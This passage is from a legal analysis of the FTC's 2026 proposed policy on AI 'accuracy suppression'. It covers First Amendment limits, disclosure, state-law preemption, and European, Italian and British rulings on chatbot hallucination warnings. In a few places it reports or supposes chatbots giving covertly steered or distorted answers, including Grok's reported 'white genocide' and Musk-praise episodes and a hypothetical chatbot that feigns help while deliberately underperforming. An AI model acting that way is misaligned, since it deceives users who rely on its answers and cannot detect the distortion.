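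The FTC offered only one piece of outside evidence about consumer beliefs, a claim that people skip fact-checking more than 90% of the time, which is based on a misreading of a study of conversations. Sayyed adds that the FTC's main support for its claim that companies secretly train models to distort facts is a single news story about an employee's remarks. He thinks the FTC should hold itself to a standard comparable to the reasonable basis it demands from advertisers.

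However, the FTC could defend a narrower version of its theory without the slogans. In its 1983 statement, the agency treated the sale of a product as a representation that the product is fit for its purpose. It should not need a survey to show that people who pay for answers to factual questions do not expect the seller to have trained the chatbot to give false ones. Nor would the café owner expect landlords to be paying for the chatbot's silence. Even Szóka and colleagues accept that product advice based on a hidden financial interest may be deceptive, and they compare it to a search engine that presents paid results as ordinary ones.

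This defence gets weaker as the hidden aim becomes more ordinary. Many users may expect a chatbot to be tactful about their writing, or cautious about elections, even if that makes it less blunt. Researchers could test this with a survey that describes a particular design choice and asks people whether they had expected it and whether it would change how they used the product. Grok's users might well answer differently from Claude's.

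#### Partial support

The state attorneys general who commented jointly accept that consumers rely on what AI companies say about their models, but the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) insists that any policy statement be based on an accurate account of how the models work. A state can hold a company to what it says without accepting that the whole industry has made the same unspoken promise.

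Other support is also partial. In *Public Comment re*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londono (2026) agree with the FTC that state AI laws raise free speech problems but urge it to restrain its use of Section 5. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from a national security think tank, describes the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue. One can accept that and still doubt the FTC's theory. Sayyed himself believes a company can deceive consumers if it designs its system to do something other than what it represents and doesn't disclose the difference.

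### Accurate compared with what

To show that a company suppressed accuracy, the FTC needs to know what the accurate answer would have been. The three digital rights groups argue that this is possible for some AI systems and not for others. A program that looks for tumours in scans can be checked for accuracy, because doctors can establish which patients had tumours. A program that ranks job applicants by promise can't be checked this way. A chatbot may get individual facts right or wrong, but the groups think calling its behaviour as a whole "accurate" makes no more sense than calling a search engine's algorithm accurate.

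They also deny that there is a neutral chatbot before the company makes its choices. After only its initial training, a model may be unable to stop writing at the right point, let alone hold a conversation. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, in which people often compare possible answers and mark the ones they prefer. Somebody has to decide whom to ask and what counts as better. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) likewise argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems.

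The lack of a neutral chatbot doesn't excuse every choice a company makes in training one. There is no neutral newspaper either, but an editor can still print a figure she knows to be false. Similarly, a company can train a chatbot to give the café owner a wrong answer about whether her lease allows subletting. But two honest advisers may disagree about whether the café is a good idea, so the FTC has no correct answer to compare with the chatbot's on that question.

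Sayyed proposes limiting the theory to things an outsider can verify, such as whether the system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. The theory would then cover a legal chatbot whose maker falsely says it searches current statutes, but not advice, persuasion or creative writing. The FTC would lose some of its ideological examples but could prove the cases that remained.

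### Judging the advertisement without judging the answers

Several opponents think the First Amendment bars the proposal however carefully the FTC defines accuracy. Szóka and colleagues cite a 2004 petition for the FTC to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then FTC chairman, declined because he saw "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news". They also note that the publishers of a 1922 encyclopedia promised accuracy, impartiality and freedom from bias of any kind, and believe the FTC could not have policed that promise either.

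Their leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned social media feeds. The Supreme Court wrote that the government has no business deciding on "the right balance of private expression". The three digital rights groups rely on the same case and compare the proposal to ordering newspapers to either report the truth as the government sees it or print a confession of bias. The Court did not decide how the First Amendment applies to training an AI model, as Sayyed acknowledges. But an agency that compares chatbots' politics with its own idea of balance would have serious trouble defending itself.

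The FTC's best response is that it regulates the advertising, not the answers. Courts have accepted this distinction, within limits. In 2020 a federal judge in Maryland declined to rule on the medical theories in *The Doctor's Guide*, a book that Agora Financial sold with claims about type 2 diabetes, but found two misrepresentations in its advertising. Agora had said that the book's programme had nothing to do with changing the reader's diet, although part of the book was about diet. It had also said that science had proved the programme could reverse diabetes in 28 days, but there was no evidence of any tests showing this.

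The court could check both claims without deciding which medical theory was best. Similarly, if a company advertised that it never instructs its chatbot to take political sides, the FTC could check that claim by reading the instructions, without deciding which side was right. It could not check an implied promise of the "best output" this way when the question is politically contested.

Szóka and colleagues also object to the FTC's view that a company's motive is irrelevant, because they believe speech is commercial only if the speaker has an economic motive. They seem to confuse the motive for steering answers with the motive for advertising. A company that steers answers out of political conviction still advertises its subscriptions to make money.

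#### Disclosure as compelled speech

The government can generally require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. Szóka and colleagues argue that telling users "this system is not designed to give the best answer" is neither, because the company presumably believed its design choices would improve the answers. Sayyed's objection is narrower. He thinks the FTC could avoid the problem by accepting the company's own factual description of what the system does.

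The three digital rights groups suggest that a law could instead require companies to publish their system prompts, the instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. These already exist, so publishing them would not force a company to profess a belief. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. But publishing a system prompt would reveal only the steering that the company had written into it. The maker of the lease chatbot could have trained it to ignore clauses that favour landlords without mentioning landlords in the prompt.

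### Examples from one side

The FTC warns about companies that distort facts to correct "historical injustices", pursue "so-called 'equity'" or adjust results to avoid discrimination claims. Sayyed objects that the FTC's examples of ideological steering all lean the same way. If undisclosed steering is deceptive, the rule should apply whatever the company's politics.

As an example from the other direction, the three digital rights groups point to periods when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated topics, or lavishly praised Elon Musk, whose company makes it. They believe people at the company had steered Grok, and they criticise the FTC for taking no action. An investigator applying the proposal would need to find out whether these episodes were deliberate or accidental.

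In the FTC's defence, an agency may illustrate a general rule with the cases that worry it most. The FTC also warns about companies that modify their systems to further "their own or their employees' political agendas", which covers agendas of any political leaning. But the groups would oppose the proposal even if it were enforced evenly. They warn that a future FTC could use the same authority over what chatbots say about vaccines or climate science.

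Sayyed also criticises the exemption for safety refusals, arguing that a user whose request is refused has also been steered away from her objective. But the case for treating refusals differently is stronger than the FTC's critics allow, because a user who gets an open refusal knows she has no answer and can look elsewhere, while a user who gets a distorted answer has no reason to look. This would not justify exempting a chatbot that pretends to help while deliberately doing the job badly.

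Szóka and colleagues think competition will solve the problem because people can put the same question to several chatbots. Comparing answers works best for obvious differences in tone or politics. A tenant who compares answers from three chatbots may notice that one left out a clause, but she can't tell whether it made a mistake or a landlord paid for the omission.

### Colorado's law and the claim that Section 5 overrides it

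Federal law can displace, or preempt, a conflicting state law even when Congress has not said so. The FTC argues that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5, and gives Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as its example. The agency fears that companies will alter their outputs to avoid a disparate impact, meaning a result that falls more heavily on one group, even unintentionally, and then hide the loss of accuracy.

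Reducing a disparity can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose 80 of 100 loan applicants from one group would repay, and 60 of 100 from another. If a lender's model wrongly rejects 20 of the 60 good borrowers in the second group, correcting that bias produces 20 more right decisions. The National Consumer Law Center has this kind of case in mind when it disputes, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the FTC's premise that addressing bias makes a system less accurate. But if a model approves exactly the people who would repay, and a rule then requires 70 approvals from each group, the model must reject 10 good borrowers from the first group and approve 10 bad ones from the second. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

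Colorado's law doesn't appear to impose such a rule. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that the state had already repealed the regulations at the centre of the dispute. The FTC knew of the change, because its own summary, reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), calls the act "recently revised". According to the three digital rights groups, the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers systems that materially influence decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment. Developers must document their systems, and companies that use them must notify the people affected. The law also divides responsibility between the two when someone sues under existing discrimination law. It excludes systems not intended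 for such decisions, so it has little to do with most questions people ask a general chatbot.

The risk of a discrimination suit could still push a developer to change its outputs. Sayyed and Steptoe both say the developer can obey state and federal law by making the change and telling users about it, as the FTC itself proposes. Courts find a conflict when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law stands in the way of what Congress wanted to achieve. Disclosure would be possible even if, as the FTC could argue, companies would hide the change because a prominent enough disclosure would drive customers away. The FTC's position would be stronger if a state banned the disclosure, or if tests showed that no wording could correct what users believed.

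The FTC has a stronger case for its more modest claim that a company can't defend deceiving its customers by saying it was complying with state law. Even the three digital rights groups accept this. If a state law violates the First Amendment, Sayyed thinks a company should challenge it on that basis. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court required closer First Amendment scrutiny of another Colorado law, which limits what counsellors may tell clients in therapy.

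### The proposal's status and effect

As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have finalised, revised or withdrawn the proposal. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can issue, and that asking the public to comment on one is unusual. Even a final version would create no new legal duties and could not by itself preempt a state law. To write a binding rule on deceptive practices, the FTC would have to follow the slower procedure in Section 18 of the FTC Act, which includes hearings.

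The three digital rights groups see the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to enforce its 2005 policy statement on internet access as a warning. The agency issued an order against Comcast for interfering with file-sharing, but a federal appeals court threw it out in 2010. The court wrote that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority".

The FTC's 1983 statement on deception is also only a policy statement, but the FTC drew its test from many decided cases, and judges have used that test for decades. In the opinion column *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan calls the 2026 theory novel. A court would have to decide for itself whether Section 5 supports it.

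A final statement could still affect the Florida suit against OpenAI, because Florida courts must give great weight to the FTC's interpretations of Section 5. Florida could cite the implied promise of the best possible output to support its claim that ChatGPT's marketing creates expectations. But OpenAI could cite the statement's view that hallucinations alone are not deceptive. The statement would probably help OpenAI more, because Florida's evidence of unreliability consists largely of answers that nobody alleges OpenAI intended to be wrong.

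## How Europe and other countries judge the same claims

The FTC does not regard hallucinations as deceptive in themselves. Italy's competition authority has asked more of chatbot companies. In April 2025 it opened a case against DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had not advertised its chatbot in Italy, for failing to tell users clearly that the chatbot might make things up. The authority relied on a European rule about omissions that goes further than the American one.

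### The European test

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) sets common rules for how companies sell to consumers, including bans on misleading actions and misleading omissions. The 27 member states apply it through their own laws, authorities and courts.

An action is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though each fact is correct. The second test closely resembles the American net impression test. An omission is misleading if the company leaves out, hides or unclearly states information the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. In both cases, the practice must be likely to lead the consumer to make a "transactional decision" she would not otherwise have made. This requirement is close to materiality in American law. The term "transactional decision" is broad,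 and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that it includes the decision to enter a shop.

Sellers can leave out more information under American law than under European law, because the FTC first looks for a false belief that the seller created. A European authority can start from what the consumer needs to know, even if the seller said nothing misleading.

Under the directive, a court or authority can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is insufficient. Unlike the American substantiation rule, the directive does not expressly require the evidence to predate the advertisement, so a company that made a claim before it had evidence has a better chance of defending it in Europe if the claim proves true. Like American law, the directive allows puffery, meaning exaggerations that are not meant literally.

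#### The average consumer and vulnerable groups

The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Judges decide how this imaginary, typical person would react. They may order a survey if they find the question difficult, but under the directive's preamble the test is not statistical.

This can change the result of a case. In the earlier hypothetical copy test, one scene in the café film misled 25 viewers in 100. That would probably be enough for the FTC to find deception, but a European judge might decide that the average viewer, like the other 75, would not have been misled.

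If a company directs a practice at a particular group, the judge considers the average member of that group, much as the FTC does. The judge does the same for a group the company did not target if the practice is likely to distort only that group's decisions, the group is clearly identifiable and especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the company could reasonably have foreseen the effect. For example, a company that advertises a general chatbot to everyone, but can see from its own data that many people with dementia use it to manage their medicines, might have to consider how those users understand its claims.

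In November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal keeps the substance of the current rules and adds nearly twenty specific duties. The test for misleading claims would therefore probably remain, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions.

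### How real consumers decide

Psychologists have long pointed out that real people are less observant and circumspect than the directive's average consumer. The Court of Justice considered this criticism in *Compass Banca*, decided on 14 November 2024. *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) recounts the facts. Compass Banca, an Italian bank, gave loan applicants an optional insurance contract to sign at the same time. The insurance covered risks unrelated to the loan, but the Italian competition authority believed that customers widely saw the two as a single offer. It wanted the bank to leave seven days between the signatures. The bank proposed other measures, and in 2019 the authority fined it €4.7 million.

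The bank appealed, and Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer is a perfectly rational buyer or a person whose judgment has limits.

The Court kept the old definition but stressed the word "reasonably". A reasonably well-informed consumer knows what any consumer can be presumed to know, not the details of a particular transaction. A reasonably observant one can still have cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in how people judge and choose. An authority that relies on such a bias must still establish that, in the particular circumstances, the practice would materially distort the average consumer's behaviour.

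The Court also held that offering a loan and insurance together is not always unfair. The offer may be misleading if it leads customers to believe they cannot have the loan without the insurance, and national courts must decide whether it does.

Commentators disagree about how much the ruling changed. Hinrichs and De Hert call it a "very cautious adaptation" and think the standard of proof is rather high. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a legal blog's commentary on the case, argues that judges are really deciding how much protection consumers deserve, which behavioural research can't settle. That seems right, and it makes European cases about AI hard to predict, because two judges could accept the same survey and still disagree about how careful a chatbot user ought to be.

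The *Compass Banca* ruling could help an authority that wants to use experiments on how people judge AI answers, such as Steyvers and colleagues' experiment on longer explanations and confidence. The ruling weakens a company's argument that a circumspect consumer is not swayed by length. But the experiment measured confidence, so the authority would still have to connect confidence to a decision, for example by showing that people who read longer answers were more likely to subscribe.

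The Court had already accepted in *Teekanne* (2015) that people do not read everything. A German tea company had put pictures of raspberries and vanilla flowers on a box of tea that contained neither. The Court held that a correct list of ingredients might not be enough to stop the pictures from misleading people. The American court that ruled on the toddlers' fruit snack had reached much the same conclusion seven years earlier.

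### Italy's case against DeepSeek

DeepSeek's website has been accessible from Italy since November 2023, and the service is free. The company told the Italian authority that it promoted the service there only by posting news on its own social media channels, so an American agency would have had very little marketing to examine.

AGCOM's *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a decision by Italy's communications regulator, reproduces the competition authority's charges against DeepSeek. The only notice in the chat window read "AI-generated, for reference only", and it was in English even when the user wrote in Italian. The home, registration and login pages did not mention false answers. DeepSeek's terms of use said that answers might contain errors and "should not be the basis for your further actions or inactions", but the terms were also in English, behind a link at the bottom of the home page.

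The authority considered the notice too generic for the average consumer. The criticism was fair, since people also call an encyclopedia a reference work. The authority argued that choosing DeepSeek over a competitor is a commercial decision even though the service is free. Without a proper warning, it said, people would choose DeepSeek mistakenly believing they could fully rely on its answers, and that mistake would affect what they did about their health, money or legal problems.

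The charges cite no survey showing that Italians believed this. The American survey suggests that full reliance is not typical among regular users there. People who have never used a chatbot may well be more trusting, but finding out would require surveying them.

DeepSeek replied that no AI company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations, and that it worked to reduce them by using varied training data and letting its models use outside sources. It also said it already showed notices under the text box and inside answers on sensitive subjects.

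#### What DeepSeek promised

DeepSeek then offered a set of commitments. In its decision of 16 December 2025, the competition authority, AGCM (2025), made them binding and closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. The company had 90 days to do the following:

- keep a notice under the text box that reads, in translation, "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies", with a link to its terms
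- show the same warning on the registration page, before the button that creates an account
- add "This answer is generated by AI. Check its accuracy" inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance
- translate its terms into Italian
- improve its models to reduce hallucinations.

Users who write in Italian see all the notices in Italian. If DeepSeek breaks its commitments, AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million and reopen the case.

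The warning on the registration page is probably the most useful addition, because new users see it before they have relied on anything. This addresses the timing problem that weakens most chat-window disclaimers in American law. The wording is a smaller improvement. AGCM thought the notice was effective because of the word "always", the explicit mention of inaccuracies, and the colour, font and size, but it mentions no user testing in its decision. Like ChatGPT's warning, the new notice gives no error rate.

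DeepSeek's promise to improve its models is unusual for a case about disclosure, and it is hard to enforce because it sets no target. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) notes that DeepSeek only has to report that it has taken the measures, not show a measurable fall in its error rate. If that rate fell from 20% to 19%, the company could say it had kept its promise.

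The two Italian regulators also disagreed about which of them should handle such cases. AGCOM, the communications regulator, argued that DeepSeek works like a search engine and falls under the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCOM enforces in Italy. AGCM, the competition authority, tested this by typing "Hi, how are you?" in Italian into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek answered that it was fine and asked how the user was. AGCM concluded that DeepSeek is more than a search engine, and that consumer law would apply to it in any case. AGCOM reserved the right to act on its own.

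#### Mistral and Nova AI

On 30 April 2026, AGCM announced that two similar cases had also ended with commitments and no finding of infringement (*The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*, 2026).

The first concerned Le Chat, a chatbot made by the French company Mistral. Mistral argued that it is common knowledge that AI systems hallucinate. It also had a help page on the subject, and its terms popped up when people first used the service. The common-knowledge argument fits the *Compass Banca* ruling well, because the average consumer is presumed to know what any consumer knows. It was Mistral's best reply to the charge, but AGCM (2026) recorded it without answering it, since accepting the commitments made a ruling unnecessary.

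Mistral agreed to display "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Learn more" in Italian on its website. In the app, where there is less space, the notice is "Possible errors in answers. Learn more". These are nearly the words that ChatGPT displayed in 2025. The Italian authority accepted them as a remedy for saying too little about errors. The case did not involve an advertisement with a false accuracy figure, so it does not establish that these notices would correct one.

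Nova AI, from a Turkish company, gives subscribers access to chatbots made by other companies. Besides the missing warnings, the authority was concerned that people could not tell what the service did with those chatbots' answers. The company agreed to explain that it offers a single interface and does not combine or process the answers. This matters because a subscriber who thinks Nova AI compares several models before answering could reasonably expect it to make fewer mistakes than any one of them.

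The three decisions bind only the companies concerned. But *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, from the advertising lawyers' network GALA, treats the DeepSeek decision as a sign of what the authority wants from other companies, in particular a permanent notice in the user's own language.

### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the European test after it left the EU. Its rules on unfair commercial practices, now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, took effect in April 2025. Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) describes them as equivalent to the regulations they replaced, which had implemented the directive. British courts do not have to follow *Compass Banca*, because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit, but they may take it into account.

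The main change is that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The FTC has no comparable power over a first false claim.

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) is for businesses that use AI to deal with customers. The CMA holds these businesses as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The Canadian tribunal took much the same position against Air Canada. The CMA also tells businesses not to overstate what their AI can do and to have a person check for hallucinations.

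One of its examples is close to a chatbot sold for its answers. A service asks customers what they want and uses an AI agent to find the cheapest deal. The CMA expects the results to be accurate, and the company to disclose prominently how much of the market the agent covered, what data it searched and any particular limitations. By analogy, the maker of the lease chatbot should tell the café owner which country's law the chatbot checks and which kinds of clause it tends to miss, which is far more information than the Italian notices give.

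#### What the advertising regulator has decided

Most complaints about British advertisements go to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which applies the industry's own code. The ASA can require an advertiser to withdraw or change an advertisement, but it can't fine anyone. Under the code, advertisers must hold documentary evidence for objective claims and must not exaggerate what a product can do, as MediaWrites' *AI and advertising* explains.

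In *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, its advice on AI assistants, the ASA states that it judges the advertisement, not the product's answers. Its example is an app advertised as calculating the nutrients in a meal from a photograph. The advertisement may be misleading if the company has no evidence that the app is accurate. The ASA also advises companies not to imply that an AI service can replace a qualified therapist.

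The closest rulings on capability concern health apps rather than chatbots. In the ASA's *P&L Studio* ruling, an advertisement for an app showed a monitor displaying blood pressure and pulse readings, above a banner with a similar monitor and the title "Blood Pressure". The ASA took the pictures to imply that the app could monitor blood pressure and heart rate, and asked the company for evidence. The company never replied. The ASA upheld the challenge and found that ignoring its enquiries was a separate breach of the code. The advertiser had to prove the implied claim, so the ASA did not have to test the app.

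The ASA's *HealthTracker Apps* ruling concerns a similar advertisement, but this time the company replied. It said it had never stated that its app could measure anything, and that Google's algorithms had generated the images that gave this impression. Google answered that advertisers are responsible for complying with the code, and the ASA ruled against the advertisement. Companies increasingly let AI assemble their advertisements, and this ruling suggests that they will be responsible for claims the AI generates.

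Lewis Silkin's *ASA upholds complaints about ad for AI tool* (2026) describes a ruling on an advertisement implying that an AI editing app could remove a woman's clothes from a picture. The ASA understood that the app did not allow nude images, so the advertisement promised something the product would not do. But the ASA's reason for upholding the complaint was that the advertisement objectified women and condoned altering their images without consent.

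### "Answers you can trust"

Suppose a company advertises a general chatbot with the slogan "answers you can trust". In the commercial, a man asks whether he can take two medicines together, reads the answer and takes both. A small notice in the chat window says that AI can make mistakes, but the commercial and the registration page carry no warning. In a copy test, the commercial leads a net 20% of viewers to believe they need not check the chatbot's medical answers. The chatbot is wrong one time in eight on questions like the man's.

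**In the United States**, the company would call the slogan puffery, and it might be right if the slogan were on a poster. But the man in this commercial trusts an answer about his health, and 20% is probably a significant minority. An error rate of one in eight would contradict the implied claim, and the notice in the chat window would not help the company much against the FTC. A Californian who sued would have a harder time than the FTC, particularly if she had seen the notice in the free version.

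**In the EU**, the 20% would not decide the case. A judge might think the average consumer knows chatbots make mistakes and would check before mixing medicines, in which case the commercial is not a misleading action. The judge might equally think someone who feels ill at midnight is less careful, which *Compass Banca* allows the court to consider. An authority could also bring the case as an omission, as Italy did, and object that the company did not warn people before they registered. That case would probably be easier to win, but it might achieve less. If the company settled by adding "always check the answers" to its registration page, the warning would contradict the commercial, which would still tell customers to trust the answers.

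**In Britain**, the ASA would ask for evidence to support the commercial. It once accepted a car insurer's claim that its policy "really solves your problems" as puffery, so the slogan alone might pass. The scene with the medicines probably would not, because it shows the product doing something the company could have tested. The CMA could also open a case over the commercial under the 2024 Act. It would face the same uncertainty about the average consumer as a European authority, but could impose a much larger fine if it won.

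If the company replaced the slogan with "98% accurate on medicines", the three systems would differ much less. Nobody could seriously call that number puffery, and regulators in all three places could ask to see the test behind it.
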